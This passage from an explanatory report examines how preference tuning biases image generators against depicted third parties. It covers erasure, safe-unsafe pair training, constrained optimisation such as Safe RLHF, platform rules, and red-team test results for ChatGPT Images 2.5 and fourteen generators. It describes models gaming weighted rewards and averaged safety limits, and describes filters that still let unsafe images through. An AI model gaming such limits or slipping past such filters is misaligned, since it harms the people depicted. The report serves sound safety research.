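The generator shifted in the direction of each reward model's bias, which is good evidence that the bias passes from the reward model to the generator. But the size of the bias was a poor predictor of the size of the shift. HPSv2.1 favoured women only slightly, yet it reduced the share of men more than the model built for that purpose.

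Tuning also made the generator's output steadier. Before tuning, the person's apparent gender stayed the same in every sampled frame of 88.5% of the videos, and tuning with HPSv2.0 raised that to 98.3%. A viewer is less likely to question a stereotype that holds steady for the whole clip, because the video looks well made, without the flickering in appearance that would look like an error.

A group can appear more often and still be treated badly. PickScore gave women slightly higher scores than men in this study and greatly increased their share of the videos, which an audit that only counted women would have recorded as an improvement. But in the experiments by Abdel Magid and colleagues, PickScore sexualized women more than any other reward model did.

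### From invented people to a colleague's photo

The direct test would be to put an identifiable person's photo through an editor before and after preference tuning, and none of these three studies did that. They used invented people or stock faces, generators that are small or several years old, and software to judge nudity, race and beauty. Their results show that certain scores tend to be higher for sexualized and idealized bodies, but not that preference tuning makes a commercial product undress a named person. The many bikini pictures Grok produced don't show this either, because users asked for them.

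The closest evidence on uploaded photos comes from Seo and colleagues, who compared three portrait editors. The editors lightened many sitters' skin and changed the apparent race of 14% of Indian sitters, compared with 1% of White sitters. But the study didn't compare versions of the same editor with and without preference tuning. FLUX.2-dev changed race and gender most, and Mannering and colleagues couldn't tell from its documentation whether it had been preference-tuned. These changes could just as well come from the training images.

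An image-editing model also has safeguards that the experiments lacked. The source photo limits how much the result can change, and some developers, including Alibaba, add a reward for keeping the face recognisable. That reward should limit changes to the face, but it doesn't cover the body or the clothes.

The pressure probably has the most effect when a request leaves details open. In the swimwear request, the generator has to choose the cut, the pose and the framing. If its training favoured more skin and a more conventional figure, the picture of the colleague could be more sexual than the requester intended. Nobody has tested this on real photographs, but a developer could do so with little effort by running the same open-ended edits through its generator before and after tuning and comparing the results for women and men.

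Milder requests raise a lesser version of the same problem. The generator might make the colleague in the birthday caricature look slimmer and younger. Some people would be delighted, and others would take it as a comment on how they look now.

### When the requester loses as well

The requester doesn't always gain from this pressure. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, wrote prompts asking for pictures most people would find unappealing, such as badly lit or distorted scenes. They then gave reward models two pictures, one that followed the prompt and one that was conventionally attractive. HPSv3 scored the picture that followed the prompt higher in only 38% of cases, which is worse than guessing. BLIP, an image-and-text model without preference tuning, did so in 97%, so HPSv3's errors probably come from its preference training rather than the difficulty of the task.

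Guo and colleagues found a similar problem with faces. They asked several generators for happy, sad, angry and fearful people, and used BLIP to score how well each face showed the emotion, from 0 to 1. A heavily tuned version of the FLUX generator scored 0.61 for happy faces but only 0.27 for angry ones, while the standard version scored 0.51 for angry faces. Somebody illustrating an article about grief or a protest would have been better off with the standard version.

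In such cases the requester and the person shown want the same thing. If a requester wants an honest portrait of a tired colleague, and the colleague wants to look like themselves, neither gets it, because the generator is tuned to the average taste of the people who compared the training pictures. Guo and colleagues also show that this isn't inevitable. Google's Nano Banana followed the unappealing prompts better than any other generator they tested and scored 0.84 for angry faces. A FLUX model tuned to one team's taste also did better than the version tuned for general appeal. It seems to matter less whether a developer tunes a model than what the reward favours and how strongly the developer applies it.

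### Changing the data and the score

The easiest change is to the question that raters answer. The experiment by Mannering and colleagues suggests that raters should be asked about image quality instead of aesthetic preference. ImageReward, whose instructions put the least weight on personal taste, was also the reward model least affected by attractiveness. But it is one of the two models that turned most Black subjects White, so better wording can reduce attractiveness bias without removing racial bias.

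A developer can also correct the score afterwards. Mannering and colleagues used

Ŝ = S + β₀ · A + β₁

where S is the original score, A is the face's predicted attractiveness and Ŝ is the corrected score. They chose β₀ and β₁ so that Ŝ would reveal as little as possible about A while staying close to S. After calibration on 1,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion v3.5, the correlation between HPSv3's score and attractiveness on 9,000 others fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction worked about as well for three other reward models and four other generators. It depends on software that predicts attractiveness, however, and so inherits that software's biases. The team also tested only the corrected scores, and didn't tune a generator on them to see whether its faces changed.

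For sexual content, *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* proposes filtering unsuitable pictures out of the preference data. Filtering is also worthwhile because earlier research cited by Abdel Magid and colleagues found child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic. But it may not be enough, because in their experiment people lost their clothes in pictures generated from prompts about pizza and fire hydrants. If raters also prefer the more revealing of two clothed pictures, a filter for explicit images will miss that preference. A reward can also reduce nudity. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) penalised unsafe pictures and cut a detector's count of nude body parts from 646 to 15 in an older generator.

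Cleaner preference data also can't undo choices that developers made earlier. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, audited LAION-Aesthetics, which was used to select training pictures for Stability AI's early Stable Diffusion models. At the threshold researchers commonly use for high quality, it favoured pictures whose captions mentioned women and disfavoured those that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. Only 3 of 1,923 nude paintings reached the same threshold, so it did not simply favour nudity. This selection affects which people appear in the pictures a generator learns from, before anyone compares two pictures it has made.

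Cai and colleagues tried the most direct remedy by building preference data with the opposite bias. They made 2.94 million pairs showing a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing, and always marked the woman as the winner. Tuning on the resulting reward model reduced the share of men in the videos from 90% to 65%. They chose not to build a neutral model because they reasoned that it would leave the generator's existing bias in place. Their result for HPSv2.1 casts some doubt on this, because its scores were nearly neutral and tuning on it reduced the share of men even further.

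They also warn that the same method could remove a group from view, and that the people affected should help decide what a fair balance is. Consulting them can set a target for the generator's pictures as a whole, but it does less for a colleague in a single photo, who may care much more about whether the generator has changed her body than about how many women it shows. A more useful measure for her is how much an edit changes the source photo in ways the requester didn't ask for. Seo and colleagues reduced such changes without any retraining by adding a description of the sitter's visible features to the instruction. On a five-point scale of racial change, FLUX.2-dev's results improved by 1.48 points for Black sitters and by 0.06 for White sitters, whose race the model had changed least to begin with.

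## How can a limit that protects third parties be trained into a model?

Correcting a biased reward can make a generator treat people better on average, but what it draws still depends on what requesters like. To protect a particular colleague, a developer needs a constraint, a limit that holds however much the requester would like the result. Lamba and colleagues note that some content must never appear, a stronger requirement than making it less preferred. A limit trained into the weights stays with the model when someone downloads it, unlike a platform's checks on requests and finished pictures.

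Developers can try to build in a limit that protects third parties by filtering the training data, erasing a person or style from a finished model, training on pairs of safe and harmful pictures, or capping the harmfulness of a model's outputs while training it to satisfy users. Filtering is standard practice for image generators, and researchers have also tested erasure and paired training on them. Most of the evidence on caps comes from language models.

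### Filtering the training data

To filter training data, developers use a classifier or a list of excluded sources to remove forbidden pictures from a raw collection, then train the generator on the rest. Black Forest Labs filters out nudity this way to make its models worse at adding it to a person's photo.

Web collections are too large to clean completely. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls full control over them nearly impossible and notes that LAION-5B still contained unsafe and illegal pictures after filtering. If one in 1,000 pictures in a collection of five billion is explicit, a filter that catches 99% of the explicit pictures still leaves 50,000.

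Removing every prohibited image from the training data would not guarantee that a generator never produces one. *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* (Huan, Lu and Aeron, 2026) studies generators of scientific data, such as molecules and simulations of chaotic systems, whose results have to obey fixed rules. Discarding every example that broke a rule could leave too little data. A generator trained on the rest could still break the rules, because a network of limited size only approximates the data it learns from. Something similar probably happens with pictures, since a model can learn much of what a nudity filter tries to keep out from beach photos and classical sculpture.

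Filtering works less well for likeness and style than for nudity. To keep an actor out of a model, the developer would have to find every picture of them, including the many whose captions don't mention them. Removing an illustrator's portfolio leaves fan copies and other artists' work in the same style in the training data. The filter also has to run before training, so an illustrator who objects after the release must wait for the next model. Filtering also doesn't keep out the colleague's likeness, which comes from the uploaded photo.

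Requesters who would wrong nobody also get worse pictures, such as a life-drawing teacher who wants a standing nude of an invented person. No later setting can fix this, because the model never learned what it needs to draw the picture well.

### Erasing a person or a style

Concept erasure changes a finished model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen subject, person or style. Gandikota, Materzynska and colleagues (2023) introduced a widely used version in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. Its input is the model and a short text, such as an artist's name. A frozen copy of the original model supplies the training target:

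target = ε_ref(z_t, ∅) − η · [ε_ref(z_t, c) − ε_ref(z_t, ∅)]

L = ‖ε_θ(z_t, c) − target‖²

As before, z_t is a noisy image, ε_ref is the frozen copy's estimate of the noise in it, and ε_θ is the estimate from the model being trained. The name to erase is c, and ∅ is an empty prompt. The difference in square brackets is the effect of typing the name, and η sets how far training pushes the model in the opposite direction. If η is 1 and one number in the frozen copy's estimate is 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.5 with the name, the target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. If η were 0, the target would be 0.2, and the model would treat the name like an empty prompt. The developer doesn't need to collect pictures of the person or by the artist, because the original model already associates the name with such pictures.

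Other methods replace the name with something harmless. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) erases ten film stars and fashion models at once, including Adam Driver and Angelina Jolie, and uses the word "celebrity" as the replacement. ChatGPT used to change "Kim Jong-un" to "a political leader" in a similar way, but here the substitution happens inside the model's weights. The user gets an image of a plausible stranger, with no explanation.

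Users ask for images of a person in more ways than by name, so *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) trains on varied prompts about each person. It uses 20 sets of prompts per celebrity for most of the methods it tests. In a test that erased ten celebrities together, the varied prompts removed them better than training on the name alone and did less damage to other content.

Erasing one person from a model can distort its pictures of other people, because faces have so much in common. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) tries to separate what is particular to one person from what all faces share. After its method erased Marilyn Monroe, the match between her name and the resulting pictures scored 17.73, compared with 19.87 for an earlier method (lower means better erasure). The paper also measured how far pictures of other people had moved from the original model's, where lower is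 again better. This distance fell from 9.33 to 4.53 for Tom Cruise and from 5.43 to 5.01 for Anne Hathaway. The newer method still changes pictures of other people, but less than the earlier one. Some older methods suppressed the target strongly but distorted faces they should have preserved.

Removing one person is even harder in group pictures. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) used prompts for two celebrities together and tried to remove only one, such as Elon Musk or Bill Clinton. Most of the existing methods it tested either altered the whole picture or failed to remove the target.

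These results are for a handful of people at a time, but an opt-out list could contain thousands. Liu and colleagues report that the available methods for erasing many concepts lose quality beyond about 100. They also tried to remove 723 harmful concepts with three earlier safety methods, and all three failed. A developer with a long list of objectors would therefore do better to block their names than to erase each person from the model, at least where it controls the service.

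Erasure also gives the colleague almost no protection, because the likeness again comes from the uploaded photo. In that case, a developer could usefully erase nudity instead.

It suits artists somewhat better, because it can break the link between an illustrator's name and their style while still letting people describe the style in other words. For an actor's face, that would be a failure, because an image of the actor does the same harm whether the prompt uses a name or a description. However, the style tests rely heavily on painters such as Van Gogh, Monet and Caravaggio. A model has probably been trained on far less of a working illustrator's art, so the results may not carry over.

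A model can sometimes regain an ability that training removed, so erasure is better evidence that the developer took care than that the model has lost the ability.

### Training on safe and harmful pairs

AlignGuard teaches a generator to prefer a safe picture when someone asks for a harmful one. It uses Diffusion-DPO, but software makes the pairs of images and no human rater compares them. Liu and colleagues built their dataset, CoProV2, in four steps:

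1. They took 723 harmful concepts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual, shocking and illegal content.
2. A language model wrote a prompt for a scene containing one of the concepts.
3. The language model rewrote the prompt to remove the concept and change as little else as possible.
4. The image generator made a picture from each prompt.

This gave 23,690 pairs. The team used 15,690 for training and kept the rest for testing. The two pictures in a pair differ mainly in what makes one of them harmful, so training focuses on that difference.

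The loss has two parts. The first teaches the generator to prefer the safe picture when it receives the harmful prompt. On its own, this would reward the generator for ignoring instructions, so the second teaches it to prefer the same picture when it receives the safe prompt, where following the instruction is correct. Without the second part, 16% of harmful prompts still produced unsafe pictures, compared with 7% when both parts were used.

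Liu and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each category. An adapter is a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Running all seven adapters at once would be slow, and they could interfere with one another, so the researchers merged them. They ran 100 harmful prompts through each adapter, recorded which adapter responded most strongly at each unit of the network, and kept that adapter's version of the unit. With the merged adapter, 4–9% of pictures were unsafe, depending on the category. With a single adapter trained on all the categories together, 16–22% were unsafe.

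The separate adapters' effects were not limited to the categories they were trained on. The adapter trained on hate reduced unsafe pictures for sexual prompts to 11%, compared with 16% for the one trained on sexual content. Liu and colleagues think the categories share visual features. This overlap helps when every category is harmful, but an adapter trained to protect one kind of third party could also affect pictures the developer never intended to limit.

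Two teams tested AlignGuard and got different results for how well it works overall. The second team, Lei and colleagues, tested it under its earlier name, SafetyDPO. Both teams used Stable Diffusion v1.5 and counted the pictures that a pair of automatic classifiers flagged.

| Test prompts | Liu and colleagues: before | After | Lei and colleagues: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoProV2 | 51% | 7% | 43% | 36% |
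| I2P | 36% | 11% | 38% | 33% |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 52% | 16% | 32% | 29% |

The tests differed. For Unsafe Diffusion, for example, Lei and colleagues list 1,434 prompts, while Liu and colleagues list 932. Lei and colleagues were also comparing AlignGuard with a method of their own. But they found equally little effect from Gandikota and colleagues' erasure method, which reduced unsafe pictures on CoProV2 from 43% to 42%, whereas Liu and colleagues had found a reduction from 51% to 22%. Differences in set-up, such as how each team trained or configured the older methods, therefore probably explain much of the gap. A developer would need to run its own test before relying on the 7%.

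The pictures for ordinary prompts changed little in Liu and colleagues' tests. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, a standard measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better, rose from 69.8 to 71.0. On the newer SDXL, it rose more, from 68.9 to 75.2.

Liu and colleagues also tried training the generator to prefer pictures closer to a refusal. When the preferred picture was plain black, 21% of the results were unsafe, and when it was a warning sign over the harmful image, 16% were. The similar safe picture worked best, with 7% unsafe, but it leaves the service to tell the requester about the change.

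*SafeDiffusion-R1* scores new pictures during training instead of relying on fixed pairs, and reports consistently better results. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) works on the part of the generator that turns the prompt into numbers, steering unsafe prompts towards safe targets and adding several penalties to keep the numbers for ordinary prompts from changing. A safeguard that acts on the words will presumably be less effective when the harm comes from combining an innocent instruction with a stranger's photo.

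None of AlignGuard's seven categories covers likeness or style. The sexual category would help protect the colleague from a nude picture, but a bloodless scene of their arrest might well pass. In principle, a developer could make suitable pairs by having the language model remove the real person's name and keep the arrest. For uploaded photos, the developer would need pairs in which the safe version replaces the colleague with an invented person or turns the scene into an obvious cartoon. Such pairs would still teach the model to avoid certain content whether or not the person shown had consented.

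Lamba and colleagues describe a more local method, Focus-N-Fix, which finds the part of a picture that a detector flags, such as an oversexualized body, and trains the generator to change only that part. This might help with a different problem, in which the request is harmless but the generator tends to make the person's clothes too revealing.

### Capping the cost to third parties

In the methods above, the developer chooses what to remove. Constrained optimisation lets the generator pursue the requester's satisfaction as far as it can within a limit on harm. It needs two scores for each picture x and prompt c: the reward r, which measures how much the requester would like the picture, and a cost k, which measures the harm to third parties. The aim is to

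maximise E[r(c, x)] subject to E[k(c, x)] ≤ d

where E is the average over the generator's pictures and d is the limit.

The alternative is to subtract the cost from the reward. To see how the two approaches differ, suppose a request could produce either image A, which is what the requester hoped for, or image B, a milder version.

| | User reward | Third-party cost | Reward − 0.4 × cost | Reward − 0.5 × cost |
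|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Image B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.575 |

Picture A (reward 0.95, cost 0.80) beats picture B (reward 0.60, cost 0.05) when the cost has a weight of 0.4, but B wins at 0.5. They tie when 0.95 − 0.80w = 0.60 − 0.05w, so w = 0.35 / 0.75, or about 0.47. A developer might therefore set the weight at 0.5 and think the colleague is protected. But if a better generator raises A's reward to 1.20, the tie moves to 0.80, and A wins again at a weight of 0.5. The colleague loses protection only because the requester would enjoy the picture more. If the developer instead rules out any picture with a cost above 0.10, A is rejected however high its reward.

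Lamba and colleagues make the same point about weighted sums in general, which a model can game by doing very well on one score and badly on another. In *BSO*, a study of language models, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show that a fixed penalty for unsafe answers matches a strict limit only as the penalty grows without bound. Very large penalties also make training unstable. They avoid this by editing the data. If people preferred the unsafe answer in a pair, the program swaps the labels, and if both answers are unsafe, it drops the pair. Applied to images, dropping such pairs would stop a model from learning which of two humiliating pictures of the colleague people prefer.

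**Finding the weight automatically.** Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, set out the best-known version of constrained training for language models. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their raters first marked each answer as safe or unsafe after considering 14 kinds of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model and the harmlessness rankings trained a cost model, whose loss for a pair is

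L = −log σ(k_1 − k_2) − log σ(s_1 · k_1) − log σ(s_2 · k_2)

k_1 is the cost of the more harmful answer, and k_2 is the cost of the other. Each s is +1 if the raters marked the answer unsafe and −1 if they marked it safe. The first term resembles an ordinary preference loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so zero marks the boundary. If images were labeled this way, a rater could record the view that neither of two pictures of a colleague should exist, which ordinary comparisons don't allow.

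Training then works with

E[r] − λ · (E[k] − d)

where λ, the multiplier, is a weight that the program adjusts as it goes. The generator changes to raise this total, and the program then updates the multiplier:

λ_new = max(0, λ + step · (E[k] − d))

If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more in the next round; if it is below, λ falls and training can put more weight on pleasing people. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses the fact that, once the reward and cost models are fixed, solving the problem requires only finding λ. Dai and colleagues trained a small language model in three rounds, and human evaluators found it more helpful and less harmful than before.

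**What an average hides.** Dai and colleagues wanted a limit on every answer, but found that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and used a limit on the average instead. In the example, suppose the cap of 0.10 applies to the average cost and the generator can mix the two results. If it produces A in a share p of cases, it needs

0.80p + 0.05(1 − p) ≤ 0.10

which allows p up to 1/15. Training would use that allowance, because each A earns more reward than a B. The multiplier would settle at about 0.47, the weight at which the two images tie. Over a million such requests, the generator could make roughly 67,000 pictures like A and still respect its limit.

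An average is a poor target here because a colleague who appears in one of the 67,000 gains nothing when fourteen other people get a mild picture. It may be a reasonable target when the same people bear the harm and enjoy the benefit.

Language models show the same effect in practice. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls it "safety compensation", because very safe answers make up for unsafe ones. Late in training under Safe RLHF, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe, while the paper's own method left only a few. That method counts only the cost above the limit and requires its average to be zero:

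E[max(k − d, 0)] = 0

Image B now contributes nothing and image A contributes 0.70, so the average is zero only if the model never generates A. A trained model will only come close to this, as the few remaining unsafe answers show.

Other researchers still limit the average but try to make that limit more reliable. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) applies a fixed penalty only when a batch's average cost exceeds the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee meeting even its average limit, and draws on a framework that meets the limit with a stated probability.

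In *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning*, Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues (2025) trained image generators with multipliers. Their models met the limits and did better than models that weighted every goal equally. But *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) classes this work, too, among methods that limit averages.

The test closest to a third party's interests concerns copying. Some prompts make Stable Diffusion v1.4 reproduce a picture from its training data, which may be private or in copyright. In *Steering Away from Memorization*, Karnik, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller that adjusts the prompt's numerical form while the generator removes noise. The controller is rewarded for how well the picture fits the prompt, and a multiplier enforces the constraint that an estimate of safety from copying must on average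 stay above a threshold. The controller reduced the score for similarity to the training picture from 0.64 to 0.23. With the reward alone, the score was 0.50, so the constraint accounted for most of the reduction. The score for fit to the prompt fell slightly, from 0.313 to 0.291, but part of the original score came from the copying itself.

This is encouraging, but the controller leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without the controller. Karnik and colleagues also use an indirect signal to measure the risk of copying, and they acknowledge that the generator may still produce a copy even when it avoids that signal.

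Huan and colleagues' method comes closer to limiting each result. The developer supplies a yes-or-no test and sets the share of results that must pass it. If 90% of the training data pass and the target is 99%, the ideal generator makes permitted examples 1.1 times as common as in the data and forbidden ones a tenth as common, while keeping the proportions within each group the same. The target can't be 100% if the training data contain any forbidden examples, because the method also penalises a generator for being unable to reproduce its data, and that penalty would become infinite. A developer that wanted a complete ban would have to filter the data first. The study didn't generate pictures of people, and a test for whether a picture wrongs the person shown is much harder to write than one for a law of physics.

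That test is the main thing missing. A cost model for images could learn to assign a high cost to a sexualized picture of a recognisable person, and a cap on that cost would be a far firmer limit than a low reward. But the cost model, like a reward model, would have no information about whether the person agreed. For now, the only way to apply a cap to every picture is to score each finished picture and withhold it if the cost is too high.

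### Limits that depend on who is asking

In Personalized Safety Alignment, Lei and colleagues give a generator a profile of its user and set the limit by that user's own tolerance. Like AlignGuard's, its training pairs each contain a harmful picture and a safe one. The generator learns to prefer the safe picture if the profile bans the concept, but to prefer the harmful picture for the harmful prompt if the profile allows it.

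The method works fairly well. With SDXL, classifiers flagged 58% of the original model's pictures for harmful prompts, compared with 39% under the most permissive of five test profiles and 9.6% under the strictest. An AI judge found that 68% of pictures stayed within the simulated user's limits, compared with 57% for the best alternative, in which a language model rewrote the prompt for AlignGuard. For profiles that the model had not seen in training, the figure was 65%. About a third of the pictures therefore still broke the user's limits. The method also did worse on harmful concepts that were missing from its training data. Under a restrictive profile, 35% of pictures for these concepts were unsafe, compared with 12% for concepts in the training data.

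In a test on Stable Diffusion v1.5, using only the profile's list of banned and allowed categories cut the share of pictures that a stricter AI classifier labelled unsafe from 78.5% to 29.4%. Adding age, religion, health and the rest of the profile lowered it only to 26.6%. A service could therefore get most of the benefit by asking users what they don't want to see, without guessing it from their faith or illnesses. Lei and colleagues also recommend that real systems put users' explicit choices ahead of such guesses.

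This works well for pictures that affect only the person who asks. A novelist may want a battlefield with wounded people, while someone recovering from an assault may want no violence, and neither choice wrongs anybody if the people in the picture are invented. If the generator applied a single rule to both, it would refuse the novelist or upset the survivor.

The argument fails when the picture shows someone else, because the user's tolerance doesn't reflect that person's interests. Under a permissive profile, the training pushes the generator towards the sexual version, so the people depicted would have the least protection from the users most likely to request such pictures of them. Harassment is an even odder choice of category, because it is defined by its effect on the target, and the harasser can usually tolerate it.

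Lei and colleagues accept part of this. They exclude illegal content, intellectual property infringement and political content from personalisation, arguing that these need the same limits for everyone. They also call for a "universal safety floor" under the personal settings to block content such as child sexual abuse material. The same floor should block sexualized pictures of recognisable people unless the person shown has agreed, as well as realistic scenes that could damage someone's reputation.

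In the notation of constrained optimisation, the user's profile u would enter the reward but not the limit:

maximise E[r(c, x, u)] subject to k(c, x) ≤ d for every picture

The novelist and the survivor would then have different rewards and get different battlefield images, but the same limit d would apply if either asked for an image undressing a colleague.

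## How well do platforms' rules and filters hold in practice?

Training a model not to produce forbidden pictures makes them rarer but does not prevent them all. Companies that run a generator as a service therefore also publish rules for users and filter both requests and resulting images.

### What the rules forbid

The table compares OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), written for ChatGPT and Sora users, with its *Usage policies* (2026), which cover all the company's services.

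| Subject | Image rules, 22 July 2025 | Usage policies, in force since 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | No edits of a real person's picture without their explicit consent; no images made to impersonate, harass or otherwise harm them | No use of a likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity"; no harassment or defamation |
| Sexual content | No non-consensual intimate images; no sexualized children | No non-consensual intimate content; no sexualization of anyone under 18 |
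| Artists | No use of intellectual property that violates others' rights | No attempts to infringe others' intellectual property |
| Complaints | Opt-out form for public figures; anyone can report content | Anyone can report misuse; users can appeal against enforcement |

Read literally, the 2025 consent rule forbids any edit of the colleague's photo that the colleague hasn't approved, including the cleaner background and the birthday caricature. Few people ask everyone in a holiday photo for explicit consent before editing it, and ChatGPT can't tell whether they did. A rule that so many users break gives OpenAI grounds to act after a complaint but does little to guide anyone beforehand. The 2026 wording is closer to something a filter can check. It allows an obvious cartoon of the colleague that doesn't amount to harassment, and forbids the realistic arrest scene.

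Neither page defines intimate content, so whether the swimwear picture counts is open to interpretation. Neither mentions artistic style, although OpenAI announced in March 2025 that it would refuse requests for living artists' styles. An illustrator relying on these pages alone would have to argue that an imitation infringes their intellectual property, but imitating a style usually doesn't infringe it.

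The complaint procedures also favour the requester. A user whose prompt fails learns about it at once and can appeal if OpenAI takes action against them. The colleague can report a picture only after coming across it.

Other companies' rules show that a written ban can achieve little. xAI's acceptable use policy had banned pornographic depictions of people's likenesses for a year, since January 2025, when Grok's users made millions of sexualized images. Many of those images showed swimwear, however, which the rule may not have covered. Midjourney's guidelines ban adult content whether the person shown is real or invented. Civitai, a site where people share image models, has banned depictions of real people since May 2025 but allows explicit pictures of invented adults. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google's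 guidelines describe safeguards for celebrities that apply to both prompts and finished images.

### The user's intent and the people affected

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: serving people's intentions, limiting harm, being honest and open, preserving people's ability to decide for themselves, and taking care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

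OpenAI treats faithfulness to intent as the foundation, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises how the other values limit it. To minimise harm, a model should respect firm safety boundaries and consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected. The user therefore directs the work, but the model should also consider how it affects the colleague. Most people would probably want a human illustrator to approach a commission in much the same way.

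The new Spec also explains how a model should use past conversations and stored memories to understand what a user wants. This context could protect a third party. If a user has spent a week complaining about a colleague and then asks for a realistic picture of the colleague's arrest, the request probably isn't a friendly joke. Context could also help a political cartoonist whose prompts would look hostile on their own.

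Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism was that many of the new examples give several reasons for the same answer, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This matters for requests about third parties, because a caricature can be affectionate and hurtful at once. OpenAI concedes that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes. For now, the colleague's protection depends at least as much on the filters as on the rules.

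### Testing the filters in ChatGPT Images 2.5

OpenAI published its safety results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026. The system checks each request and each finished picture, and also analyses an uploaded photo together with the instruction to look for malicious edits. OpenAI's list of safeguards for its previous generator, Images 2.0, did not include this combined analysis. The addition is sensible because either the photo or the instruction can look harmless on its own.

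OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce images that break its rules. Each attempt could end with a safe image, a block or an unsafe image shown to the user. Images 2.5 has two versions, Sunburst and Flare. The table gives the results for Sunburst, with the older generator's failures in the last column.

| Type of prompt | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Unsafe image shown by Images 2.0 |
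|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Mixed group, including compromising depictions of real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

Nearly all the sexual prompts were blocked, whereas about nine in ten political prompts produced a safe picture. Protection against sexual images therefore depends unusually heavily on the filters, and a weakness in them would matter more than for political images.

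The 0.52% figure is imprecise. The percentages for sexual prompts are consistent with a set of 193, in which one unsafe image got through, compared with two for Flare (1.04%) and four for Images 2.0. With one failure in 193 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 3%. OpenAI's statistical tests found no significant difference between the old and new generators in the share of unsafe images shown, for any type of prompt.

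Even a low failure rate can produce many harmful images on a popular service. If users made a million similarly hostile sexual requests, a rate of 0.52% would let through about 5,200 images. OpenAI cautions that its test prompts don't reflect how often people make such requests. It monitors use of the service as well as individual images, so a user who keeps sending abusive requests may lose access before one succeeds.

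OpenAI's categories are the main obstacle to judging how well third parties are protected. The mixed category combines compromising depictions of real people with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to get round the safeguards and requests based on images. The rate for real people could be much higher or lower than the category's 1.64%. The sexual category doesn't separate real people from invented ones. OpenAI also did not report how often attempts to sexualize a stranger's uploaded photo succeed, which would be the most useful figure here.

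Ding and colleagues cite an earlier WIRED investigation, which found that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to strip women in photos down to bikinis. That report preceded Images 2.5, and OpenAI's test might not have counted a bikini picture as a violation anyway.

OpenAI also did not report how often Images 2.5 wrongly blocked requests. All the prompts in the test were meant to cause a violation, so every block counted as a success. A system that refused every request would have scored perfectly on that measure.

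### What Sony's researchers found

Companies usually choose the prompts, categories and definition of failure when they test their own generators, so outside tests are valuable. Hoag and colleagues, who work for Sony AI and its parent company, tested 14 image generators in March 2026 with the same 1,809 prompts. Eleven were hosted services and three were open-weight models that the team ran itself. The prompts covered 201 subjects in five categories: celebrities, superheroes and villains, cartoon characters, video game characters, and company logos.

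Each subject appeared in nine prompts. One gave only the name, two gave the name with a description, and six described the subject without naming it. The researchers recorded a refusal when a service returned an error indicating content moderation. Otherwise, an AI model judged whether the picture contained a recognisable person, character or logo.

| Generator | Prompts refused | Prompts that gave a recognisable subject |
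|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (open weights) | 0% | 34% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (hosted) | 1% | 41% |
| Google Imagen 4 | 5% | 49% |
| Google Nano Banana | 11% | 45% |
| OpenAI DALL·E 3 | 11% | 18% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16% | 40% |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31% | 19% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37% | 14% |
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% | 17% |

None of the open-weight models refused anything. Services that refused more prompts tended to produce fewer recognisable subjects, but there were exceptions. Titan refused more prompts than Nova Canvas and still produced slightly more recognisable subjects. DALL·E 3 refused fewer prompts than GPT Image 1 and produced less than half as many recognisable subjects. DALL·E 3 tends to replace names in prompts, which would explain that result, because a picture of an anonymous politician counts as neither a refusal nor a likeness. Refusal rate alone is therefore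 a poor guide to how well a service protects the people it could depict.

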